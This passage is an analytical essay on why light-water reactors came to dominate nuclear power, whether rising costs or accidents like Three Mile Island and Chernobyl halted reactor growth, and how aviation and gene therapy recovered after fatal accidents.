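Arthur's full model also includes chance. Suppose that half of the power companies prefer A and half prefer B, that they place orders in a random sequence, and that either group abandons its favourite once the other design is three orders ahead. Each order is equally likely to go to either design until one is three ahead, and that design then wins every later order. If the two start level, each has an even chance of winning. If military orders put A two ahead at the start, its chance rises to five in six. A few military orders can therefore make one outcome much more likely without guaranteeing it.

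A government can reverse the result cheaply only if it acts early. After the four naval orders in the first example, it could bring B level with A by paying the next two buyers slightly more than 2 and 1, or about 3 in total. If it waited until power companies had bought six more of A, A would be worth 18, and the government would have to subsidize eight buyers of B in turn, starting with slightly more than 8 for the first, for a total of about 36. This is why Arthur expects small subsidies for an excluded technology to fail.

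Whether the larger subsidy would be worthwhile depends on how long the learning lasts. If every order adds 1 forever, A stays 8 ahead after equal numbers of further orders, and there is no reason to switch. But if each design stops improving after ten orders, A stays at 18 while B eventually reaches 20. Switching would then cause losses at first, but later gains would make up for them by the 28th order of B.

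The savings from construction experience seem to have levelled off quickly. Cowan cites a 1982 estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first nuclear plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second lowered it by only 4% more. On these figures, a rival design could have closed much of the cost gap after a few plants. Falling construction costs alone are therefore a rather weak explanation for lock-in.

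Confidence may have mattered more. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Nobody had run a reactor of that size for long, so utilities were relying on manufacturers' promises about the next generation. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that expectations about other buyers' choices can strengthen lock-in even when those expectations are rational. A utility that expects most others to buy light water can expect spare parts, trained operators and fuel suppliers for it.

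### Learning what a design is worth

Operating a reactor can improve it, but it also shows how good the original design was. Cowan compares this second kind of learning to playing a slot machine with several arms, each with a different and unknown chance of paying out. A player can learn about an arm only by playing it, and each turn on an unfamiliar arm is a turn not spent on one that already seems good.

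Suppose twenty utilities each need a reactor and know that a light-water reactor is worth 10. A rival design is equally likely to be worth 6 or 12, for an average of 9, and one trial would reveal which. A utility that considers only its own return will choose light water, even though a trial would benefit the industry as a whole. The first utility to try the rival would expect to lose 1, but the other nineteen would have an even chance of gaining 2 each, a combined expected gain of 19.

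The uncertainty was at least this large in the 1950s. A 1954 summary of American studies estimated that electricity would cost 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from a boiling-water reactor (another light-water type), 0.65 cents from a fast breeder (a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes) and 0.68 cents from a pressurised-water reactor. A sodium-graphite reactor was the most expensive at 1.03 cents, but the engineer who compiled the estimates warned that even this gap might fall within the margin of uncertainty. Nobody at the time had good grounds for calling light water the best choice, though it didn't look like the worst.

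Public research funding could have paid for the trials that utilities wouldn't run. The American national laboratories studied many designs until about 1968, when Milton Shaw, the head of the Commission's reactor research, put nearly all of his division's resources into a sodium-cooled breeder. Shaw was a protégé of Rickover and had led the Shippingport team. Rofer argues that Shaw brought the Navy's focus on a single objective to laboratories that were used to exploring several designs.

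Rofer had worked in a reactor division at Los Alamos that closed in the reorganisation, so she isn't a neutral witness. She also says a full explanation would require research in the Commission's archives. If she is right, the Navy influenced civilian reactors through its management habits as well as its orders. But Shaw was trying to replace light water in the long run. His breeder programme failed, and the alternatives had been abandoned, so light water had even less competition.

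### Britain, France and Canada

Britain and France wanted plutonium for bombs rather than submarine engines, and they built different power stations, as we would expect if military demand decides the civilian design. Plutonium forms when uranium-238, the main component of natural uranium, absorbs a neutron, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium can produce it along with electricity. Britain approved Calder Hall in 1953 to produce both, and France's first gas-graphite reactor, at Marcoule, made the plutonium for the bomb that France exploded in 1960.

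Britain and France had other reasons besides plutonium for choosing this design. The United States had cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946 and restricted exports of enriched uranium, so they had little alternative to natural uranium even for purely civilian stations. Britain had at first planned to cool its reactors with water, as the Americans did at their Hanford plutonium plant, but switched to gas partly because of safety concerns and a lack of suitable sites. Military needs still explain much of the choice of natural uranium and graphite.

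The British case does not easily fit a simple explanation based on head starts. In 1955 the government announced twelve nuclear stations totalling 1,500 to 2,000 megawatts, and after the Suez crisis it roughly tripled the target. Shippingport was tiny by comparison. Gas-graphite was therefore ahead in civilian power stations in the late 1950s, and light water was ahead only if naval reactors are included. By the end of 1960, 13 nuclear ships had been launched and 33 more were under construction. Cowan's argument holds only if this naval experience helped power-station builders a lot.

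Duncan Burn, an economist who studied the British programme, blamed its commercial failure on how the government ran it. He thought Britain committed itself to one family of reactors too early, expanded the programme before it knew enough, and gave control of research to a public monopoly. Five industrial groups then built five stations with so many design changes that each was practically a prototype. If so, Britain had plenty of orders but learned little from each that it could apply to the next.

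Di Nucci replies that Burn gives too little weight to American military spending and subsidies. The two explanations are compatible, since military support could have put light water ahead while British mismanagement kept gas-graphite from catching up. But to the extent that mismanagement explains the outcome, light water's success is weaker evidence about the merits of the two designs.

France already had several gas-graphite stations of its own when President de Gaulle left office in 1969. It then switched to light water reactors, mostly under American licences. The French military had favoured gas-graphite, but in the much larger international market that design lost to light water, which the American military had favoured.

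Canada had chosen not to build a bomb and had no nuclear navy. It developed the Candu, a heavy-water power reactor that could use natural uranium and so needed no enrichment plant. A demonstration reactor of about 20 megawatts started up in 1962, but the first large station did not begin operating until 1971, when light-water reactors already dominated the market. This slow progress is what one would expect if military orders speed up the design that receives them. However, Canada was not free of military influence, because it had taken part in the Manhattan Project, and its small economy would probably have slowed any design.

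The Candu's survival also shows that the lock-in was incomplete. Heavy-water reactors still make up about a tenth of the world's total. Some countries valued independence from foreign enrichment enough to accept a design with fewer users. In the simplest version of Arthur's model, one technology eventually takes the whole market, but he allows that technologies can share a market when the benefits of further adoption run out.

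### Was light water the worse design?

The history supports Cowan's account of the head start fairly well, but light water's supposed inferiority is harder to establish. Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive, and he concedes that light water can't be proved inferior by this definition.

Cowan has some indirect evidence. One measure of performance is the load factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. In international figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had a higher average load factor than light-water reactors. Light water looked much better when he compared national averages, because Belgium and Sweden ran their reactors extremely well, but it still came second.

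Load factors are a poor test of cost, though. Some of the gap arises because a Candu can refuel while it runs, whereas a light-water reactor has to shut down. A reactor that runs more of the time can still lose money if it costs more to build. Cowan's figures also don't adjust for differences in regulation. The estimated cost of electricity from a Candu depended on whether one assumed the average load factor worldwide or the higher one that the utility Ontario Hydro expected under its own management.

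A reactor design's early record can be misleading. From 1965 Britain ordered advanced gas-cooled reactors, which kept the graphite and carbon dioxide but used enriched uranium. The programme was a commercial disaster, but Cowan notes that by the mid-1980s these reactors had begun to look more reliable than the other types. Their early failure therefore does not by itself show that the world was lucky to have chosen light water.

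The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in to inferior technologies is common. They re-examined the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur offers as a clear case of lock-in, and found the evidence for the supposedly better Dvorak layout weak. They also distinguish choices that look bad only in hindsight from choices that people could have improved on with what they knew at the time. They expect the second kind to be rare, because anyone who knows of a better product can profit by promoting it until it catches on.

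By that standard, choosing light water was probably not a clear mistake. The 1954 cost estimates gave no strong reason to prefer another design, and the critics inside the Atomic Energy Commission could not say which rival would turn out better. But the argument about profit is less convincing for reactors than for keyboards, because anyone promoting a rival reactor would have had to pay for several power stations, and competitors could have used much of what the promoter learned from them. The critics were also right that the Commission was committing itself before it knew much about the alternatives, even if light water later proved good enough.

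Later operating records have weakened the case that light water performs badly. All American power reactors now use light water, and the International Atomic Energy Agency puts their average availability at 93.2% for the three years to 2024, compared with 82.3% for reactors worldwide. Availability is the share of its maximum output that a reactor can supply. Since about 85% of the world's reactors also use light water, most of that difference must come from how countries run their reactors rather than from the design. The Energy Institute likewise reports that American reactors do well because utilities have become more efficient. Some of the gap that Cowan found in 1987 may also have come from how reactors were run.

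These records can't show that light water was the right choice in the 1950s. Utilities improved its performance over decades, in hundreds of reactors, and Arthur's model predicts that whichever design gets ahead will improve in this way. The advanced gas-cooled reactor never had the same opportunity to improve, because only Britain built it. It still accounts for eight of Britain's nine operable reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025).

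## Was it accidents or cost that stopped the growth of nuclear power?

In 1985 the world had 363 operating power reactors, and the number was growing fast. Almost forty years later there were only 440. A common explanation is that accidents frightened the public, and that governments then stopped approving reactors and regulators made them harder to build. The rival explanation is that reactors had already become too expensive and power companies would have stopped ordering them even without an accident.

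The timing of reactor orders can help show whether accidents or cost stopped the growth of nuclear power. If accidents were the cause, orders should have held steady until an accident and then dropped, whereas rising costs should have made them drop earlier, in the countries where costs rose most. The number of reactors in operation is a poor guide to when growth stopped, because reactors take years to build and the total keeps rising long after orders stop.

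### Construction starts after three accidents

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material inside keeps decaying. Its cooling therefore has to work even in a badly damaged plant, and the Institute for Progress counts this requirement among the main reasons reactors cost so much to build.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, kept almost all of the radioactive material inside.

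On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded because of negligent operation and serious flaws in its design. The burning core released radioactive material for about nine days, and some of it fell as far away as Wales and Scotland.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power that the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

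Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, tested how Three Mile Island and Chernobyl affected the capacity of the reactors that 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009. Construction starts fell worldwide after Chernobyl, while Three Mile Island had a lasting effect only in the United States. This pattern is consistent with people reacting mainly to accidents that happen in their own country or send fallout across their borders.

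Construction starts are a good measure because they change within a few years of a decision. Csereklyei also finds that the effect of Chernobyl wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years, but her data end 23 years after the accident, so nobody had yet observed the longer recoveries. Energy use and worries about energy security also affected construction, and countries that already had reactors tended to build more.

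Her data end before the 2011 Fukushima accident. By then western countries were starting to build so few reactors that the accident could do little to slow growth. Its clearest effect was on existing reactors. Germany closed about half of its reactors soon after the accident, and Japan had shut down all of its reactors by May 2012. Gallup found that support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, although factors other than the accident could have contributed to the drop over those six years.

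### Politics after Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, argue that interest groups turned fear after the 1986 Chernobyl accident into a lasting halt to the growth of nuclear power. They studied 34 countries that have built nuclear stations. After the accident, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, depending on how the calculation allows for economic growth and earlier trends. The fall was 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and at most 0.3 in the others. Those 15 democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors at the time.

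In a democracy, voters and companies have many chances to object between a nuclear station's approval and its completion. Coal, oil and gas companies had a strong motive to object because reactors competed with them. The study therefore compares fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations with votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Members who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, and the link was strongest when the vote was close.

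Donations from fossil-fuel firms also rose by about 40% relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, and by about 145% after Fukushima. The 1986 increase is only marginally statistically significant, and it reflects more firms giving money, not larger gifts. Donations could also have followed votes rather than influenced them, if companies gave more to politicians who had already turned against reactors.

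Among the three largest dailies in each American state, those that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles after Chernobyl. A paper with twice the share of such advertising printed roughly a fifth more. The data cover the months just before and after the accident. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy extra advertising that year, so Makarin and colleagues suggest that editors were protecting existing income. But a newspaper in a coal or oil region also has many readers who work in those industries, and it may have been writing for them.

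In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these MPs' anti-nuclear speeches increased by 0.13 a month more than other MPs' did, a large change given that the average MP made only 0.02 a month. The mining-sponsored MPs did not talk more about health or clean water, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar change, so a general concern for safety probably does not explain the increase. It began in 1987, as an election approached, rather than in the first months after the accident.

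Parliament rarely voted on nuclear questions, so none of this shows that the unions stopped a reactor. Britain approved a new reactor at Sizewell in 1987 but gave up plans for three more in 1989, when preparations to privatise the electricity industry exposed how much nuclear power cost.

The slowdown also left democracies with older reactors, because power companies kept stations running past their planned retirement. The average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Older reactors and older designs have more reported incidents, so public fear of accidents may have made some kinds of accident more likely.

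Makarin and colleagues also estimate that fossil-fuel pollution from the power stations that ran in place of the unbuilt reactors caused the loss of 318 million years of life. They warn against taking the figure literally. Their pollution data begin only in 2001, and they could not estimate the harm avoided by having fewer reactors that might melt down. The calculation also assumes that Chernobyl prevented 389 reactors, more than the world had in 1985. For that to be true, the growth of earlier decades would have had to continue, but American orders had collapsed long before the accident.

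The study's date for the break is also less informative than it looks, because the study counts reactors in operation. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, estimated that an American company applying for a construction permit in 1970 would wait more than nine years for the station to enter service. Most of the reactors that opened, or failed to open, in the late 1980s therefore depended on decisions made in the 1970s. Simply comparing the years before and after 1986 will also attribute to Chernobyl the effects of anything else that changed then, such as the fall in oil prices.

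An accident can still have an immediate effect by delaying stations that are nearly finished. An earlier abstract of the same research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could explain why the slowdown was so abrupt, but not why so few new stations were on the way.

The study probably understates the reaction in one respect, because it leaves out countries that gave up before completing a reactor. Poland was building a station at Żarnowiec on the Baltic coast when Chernobyl exploded. According to the London Ukrainian Review's *The Political Afterlife of a Nuclear Catastrophe*, opponents went on hunger strike, occupied rooftops and held marches of mothers with prams, and nearly a million people took part in a regional referendum in 1990. Poland abandoned the station, though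 its economy was in crisis at the time. Makarin's *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* lists the study with the note "major revision coming", so the estimates may change.

### American orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

General Electric's cheap offer for Oyster Creek in 1963 was a turnkey contract, under which the manufacturer designs and builds a station and gets it licensed, all for a fixed price. General Electric apparently expected to lose money on the first one and break even after two more, as experience lowered its costs. General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 reactors this way by mid-1966. The utilities reported paying $1.25 billion for them, but an Atomic Energy Commission study later put the real cost at $2.33 billion, which means the manufacturers lost more than $1 billion. Montgomery and Quirk call these figures educated guesses, but executives at the two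 companies gave a similar total.

The turnkey contracts hid the true cost of reactors from the next customers. Utilities ordered 21 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and nearly all the 1967 buyers had to pay for any overruns themselves. They based their estimates on the turnkey prices and expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt of capacity, as larger coal stations had.

The average cost estimate for reactors ordered in 1967 rose from $148 per kilowatt in January 1968 to $539 by April 1976. General prices rose by about two-thirds over that period, so the estimated cost had more than doubled after inflation three years before the Three Mile Island accident.

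Orders for nuclear stations held up for a surprisingly long time. Coal was also becoming more expensive, and price controls let utilities earn a return on whatever they invested, so high costs deterred them less than they would have deterred an ordinary company. Orders then collapsed within a year, according to figures compiled by Montgomery and Quirk.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Net orders |
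|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 33 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 32 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Utilities cancelled another eight in 1977. An accident in 1979 can't have caused any of this.

Slower growth in demand was part of the problem. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973 and by about 3% a year afterwards. A utility planning twelve years ahead would expect to need 2.25 times as much electricity at the old rate but only about 1.4 times as much at the new one, so many of the stations on order had no customers for their power.

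Borrowing also became more expensive. The interest rate that American banks charged their best customers rose from about 6% in early 1977 to nearly 12% by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and it passed 20% at the end of 1980. Higher interest rates raise the cost of a nuclear station more than that of a gas-fired one, because most of a nuclear station's cost comes before it sells any electricity. The accident's effect is harder to measure because the worst years for borrowing came just after it.

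In *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, Koomey (2013) reports that he and Nathan Hultman calculated that 40% of the reactor cancellations by American utilities between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident could therefore have caused at most 60% of the cancellations, and probably much less, since slow demand and high interest rates would have ended some of the later projects anyway.

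The accident may still have prevented a recovery. Orders had dropped once before, from 31 in 1967 to 8 in 1969, and then risen to a new peak. In 1978, Montgomery and Quirk could not tell whether the latest collapse was another pause or permanent.

### Why costs rose

Before 1970, nuclear plants were probably delayed mainly because the industry had grown too fast. In 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff could process an uncontested application in ten months, but by 1970 the pre-hearing review alone took a year and a half. Factories also delivered reactor vessels late. In a survey published that year, utilities blamed labour trouble for delays at 28 stations and public opposition for delays at 16.

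For the period after 1970, Montgomery and Quirk give more weight to opponents who intervened in licensing. Some wanted stricter safety standards, while others objected to the heating of rivers or to the market power of large utilities. In 1971, a court decision on the Calvert Cliffs station in Maryland forced the Atomic Energy Commission to carry out full environmental reviews. Reactor costs rose faster than construction costs in general, so ordinary inflation can't account for the whole increase. Part of the increase therefore came from public opposition, even without a major accident.

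International comparisons suggest that this rise was not inevitable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found much milder increases in many countries than in the United States, and falling costs in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". France built light-water reactors under American licences, which makes it a useful comparison. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that reactors in France's main early series typically took 65–90 months to build, with only modest cost increases, while American building times rose from 40–60 months in the 1960s to 150–200 months.

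Lovering and colleagues used overnight cost, which is what a station would cost if builders finished it in one night and paid no interest. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* that this leaves out one of the main ways reactors become expensive. They also calculate that the French figures omit about €33 billion, mostly interest, from a true total of €106 billion. South Korea was the only country where costs kept falling in the modern period, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit.

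These objections seriously weaken the claim that costs need not rise, but they do less to weaken the finding that American costs rose unusually fast, which both sides accept. Both sides also accept that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs by bringing new rules and longer construction. Reactors that were under construction at the time and later completed had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, a figure Pielke takes from Lovering and colleagues. Costs had already been rising for a decade, however, so only part of that difference can be due to the accident.

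New rules were not enough on their own to ruin a project, since some American builders coped well with them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the pro-nuclear think tank behind the study, gives the example of the second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida. It was under construction when the accident happened and still took only six years to build. It cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, less than a third as much as the most expensive American stations of the period.

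### How much was due to safety rules

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to separate safety rules from other causes of rising costs. They first checked whether the American average hid some designs that became cheaper with repetition, but costs rose for all four of the standard designs that utilities built in large numbers. For three of the four, the first station was the cheapest. The price of integrated circuits, by contrast, fell with every doubling of output.

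For one standard Westinghouse station, the study divided the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs, which include engineers' design work, supervision and temporary buildings rather than the physical parts of the station, made up 72% of it. A 1988 government cost report listed causes including new safety rules, repeated design changes in response, work that crews had to redo and low morale.

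Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspections and procedures that interrupted work on site. They attribute roughly another 40% to other losses of productivity, and the remaining 30% to research and redesign. Workers in one survey were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools and materials or because several crews were trying to use the same space.

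The 30% probably underestimates the cost of safety. Some of the redesign was also for safety, and crews' installation of steel and concrete slowed abruptly between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, so some of what the study counts as poor productivity may have started with the accident. The division of costs between causes also depends on the researchers' judgement about what slowed the work, and the direct cost of the building is only 3 to 4% of a station's total.

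Touran (2020) cites a lower figure for the Three Mile Island accident itself. Retrofits, which are changes to a station after its design is settled, added about 28% to capital costs on average. The accident accounted for 12% of that increase, adding a little over 3% to the cost of a station. Other regulation accounted for half of the retrofit costs. For example, after a fire at the Browns Ferry station in Alabama in 1975, owners had to install additional control cables and put fire walls between them. Touran's figures cover the changes but not the time that stations lost while builders made them.

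### What a four-year delay costs

The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* calls delay a critical element in the rise of costs after the earliest plants, because utilities had to keep paying interest before the new plants earned any revenue.

Suppose a station needs $1 billion of work, and its owner borrows the money at 10% annual interest and spends it evenly over six years. The owner owes $1.35 billion when construction ends. If the finished station then stands idle for four years while the owner waits for a licence, the debt grows by 46% to $1.97 billion, without any further work on the station.

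A delay early in the project adds less to the cost. If the owner spread the same $1 billion evenly over ten years instead of six, the total would rise 24%, to $1.67 billion. The interest rate matters just as much. At 5%, four idle years at the end would add only 22%.

Rule changes usually add work as well as time. Suppose that new rules in the original example require another $200 million of construction, spread over the four years of delay. The total becomes $2.22 billion, 64% more than the owner expected, although the overnight cost rises by only 20%. About $670 million of the extra $870 million is interest, so financing would look like the main problem in the accounts even though the rules caused the whole increase.

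High interest rates and new rules multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to say how much each contributed. Many of the cancelled American stations might have been completed if either interest rates had been lower or the rules had been stable.

The Seabrook station in New Hampshire had a delay of about this length. Builders essentially finished its first reactor in 1986. The governor of neighbouring Massachusetts then refused to take part in evacuation planning, citing Chernobyl. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988, and the reactor did not enter commercial service until 1990. But Seabrook was already far over budget by 1986, and the same delay might not have bankrupted the owner of a cheaper station.

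Reactor orders in the United States suggest that cost, more than accidents, stopped growth, as long as cost includes weak demand and the work that opponents and regulators added before 1979. The Three Mile Island accident that year then made unfinished stations more expensive and a recovery less likely. Chernobyl explains more of the slowdown elsewhere, because construction starts fell after it in countries around the world that had kept building after Three Mile Island. But Britain's experience in 1989 suggests that even outside the United States, governments found it easier to give up reactors that were also bad value.

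### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Weak demand for electricity helped to end American reactor orders. Demand is now rising after about fifteen years of little growth, partly because of data centres, and this is helping to revive orders. Technology companies want power at all hours, and a delay to their computing may cost them more than expensive electricity does.

In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor had run for decades after the accident at the neighboring one, and closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2025 its owner, Constellation, moved the planned restart up to 2027. Google is backing Hermes 2, a new station in Tennessee. Its developer, Kairos Power, broke ground in April 2026. The station will produce 50 megawatts, about a twentieth of the output of a large conventional reactor.

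Restarting an old reactor avoids most of the cost of building one, so we can learn little from restarts about whether new reactors have become affordable. The most recent large American project was the expansion of the Vogtle station in Georgia. Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that its estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, with several years of construction left.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also requires the Commission to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. Another sets a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

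Quicker decisions would help if delay is as expensive as the example suggests, and keeping the rules the same during construction would help even more. But the changes would also relax safety requirements. SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reports a proposal to let some companies leave out the thick containment structure if they can show on paper that their reactor is safe without it. The Commission was also considering exemptions from emergency planning outside the station. Edwin Lyman, a physicist and long-standing critic of the industry, thinks the United States is repeating faults that the Commission itself identified in the Soviet system after Chernobyl.

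The first proposal would save little on a conventional station, since the containment building is a small share of the direct cost. New designs might save more. The political risk could be larger. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Trump fired one of the regulator's commissioners without cause a few weeks after signing the orders, which raised doubts about the regulator's independence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers lasting public confidence essential for finding sites and building stations, and an accident at a reactor that had received an exemption would be especially hard to explain to the public.

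Military demand has returned too. One of the four orders requires the Army to have a reactor running at an American base by 30 September 2028. In October 2025 the Army announced Janus, a programme under which companies would build and own very small reactors at its bases. The Pentagon is building a transportable reactor in Idaho under a separate programme, Project Pele.

A military base that must keep working when the public grid fails has good reason to pay more for electricity than a town would. Military orders could therefore support a new reactor design while it is still expensive, as Air Force orders did for integrated circuits. But no standard American reactor design has yet become cheaper as more were built. Developers hope to achieve this by building small reactors in factories. The Army also needs reactors that are compact and easy to transport, so it may fund designs better suited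 to a remote base than to supplying a city.

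## Why do some accidents lead to repairs and others to retreat?

Airliner crashes have killed tens of thousands of people, far more than any accident at an American reactor, yet air travel has grown for most of its history. After a bad crash, regulators may ground one type of aircraft while engineers look for the fault and passengers fly on other types. Power companies and gene-therapy investors have sometimes retreated much further after fewer deaths.

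### Two grounded airliners

On 2 May 1952 the Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to enter passenger service. Exactly a year later a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board, and an Indian inquiry blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954 another broke up near the island of Elba in good weather, killing 35 people.

Airlines stopped flying the Comet while de Havilland modified it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* quotes the aim of these changes as "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The engineers considered engine fires, the flying controls and wing fatigue, but not fuselage fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and Britain withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

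Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights, and it failed at the corner of a squarish window after 1,830 simulated ones. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

De Havilland had expected a Comet to last for 10,000 flights, and its test fuselage had survived 16,000. But the company had earlier pumped the same fuselage up to twice its normal pressure to prove its strength. The overload made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet in service. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to test fatigue on a cabin not already used for strength tests.

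A warning about cabin fatigue first reached de Havilland in 1952 through one engineer's work on Royal Air Force transport aircraft, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company took it seriously enough to run a fatigue test, but mistakenly trusted the result.

Finding and fixing the fault kept the Comet out of airline service for four years. The improved Comet 4 carried passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707 did, so the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* is slightly early in saying that the 707 and Douglas DC-8 already dominated the jet market when the Comet 4 emerged. But the 707 carried roughly twice as many people and would probably have outsold the Comet even without the grounding. Because of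 the grounding, de Havilland lost the years in which it would have had no western competitor.

The British government helped the Comet to survive. In February 1955 the transport minister told Parliament that the Royal Air Force was ordering a modified version and that the state airline BOAC was thinking of raising its order to 20 aircraft (Hansard, 1955). Most airlines kept flying propeller aircraft, and passenger numbers rose throughout the 1950s. The accidents probably delayed jet travel a little, but their main effect was to change which companies sold jets.

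Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manuals. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and to act only once, and American regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. Chinese airlines waited until January 2023 to resume flights.

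Boeing's total airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while those of its European rival Airbus rose from 800 to 863. Airbus gained so little at first because it already had years of orders to fill. Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders for the MAX, but most customers waited for it. World passenger traffic grew by about 4% in 2019, compared with about 7% the year before, and the airlines' trade association blamed the slowdown mainly on a weaker economy. The pandemic makes it impossible to see any longer effect on air travel.

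### A death in a gene-therapy trial

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing or adding genes in a patient's cells, often with a modified virus to carry the new gene. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, died four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him such a virus. His immune system had reacted violently to it. He had a mild form of an inherited disorder in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood, and he was controlling it with drugs and a strict diet. The trial was testing whether the treatment was safe enough to develop for babies with the deadly form.

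The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level exceeded the trial's limit. They had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and their consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after similar treatment. The FDA halted the university's gene-therapy trials in January 2000. A wider review of trials with the same kind of virus found 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which researchers had promptly reported to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

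The second setback came in 2002, when children in a French trial began to develop leukaemia. They had been born with almost no immune system, and the treatment had given most of them a working one. But the virus used to deliver the treatment's gene had inserted it next to a gene that can cause cancer. Five of the 20 children in this trial and a similar one in London eventually developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

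The number of new gene-therapy trials worldwide fell by roughly a quarter between 1999 and 2003, and many companies and investors left the field. It is hard to say how much of this the deaths caused. Biotechnology shares crashed in the spring of 2000, months after Gelsinger died, so money would have become scarce anyway. A review for the NIH had already concluded in 1995 that no gene-therapy trial had clearly shown a benefit to patients. Gene therapy was in some trouble before its best-known accident, as American reactors were before Three Mile Island.

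Gene therapy recovered largely by switching to different viruses. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania research, agreed not to run human trials for several years, and his laboratory looked for safer ways to deliver genes. It found several new types of adeno-associated virus, which is quite different from the adenovirus that killed Gelsinger, despite the similar name. One of them carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease in infants that the FDA approved in 2019. The FDA had first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017, eighteen years after Gelsinger's death.

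The accident therefore affected the direction of the research as well as its pace. Researchers might have moved to the newer viruses anyway, because the body often destroyed cells that had received genes from adenoviruses, but the death gave them a strong reason to do so sooner.

The FDA has reacted differently to recent deaths. In July 2025 it asked the company Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, after patients had died of liver failure. Within two weeks it let shipments resume for boys who could still walk, because the deaths from Elevidys had been among patients who could not. Doctors had treated hundreds of patients by then, and regulators could restrict the treatment to those at lower risk.

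### A pause before any accident

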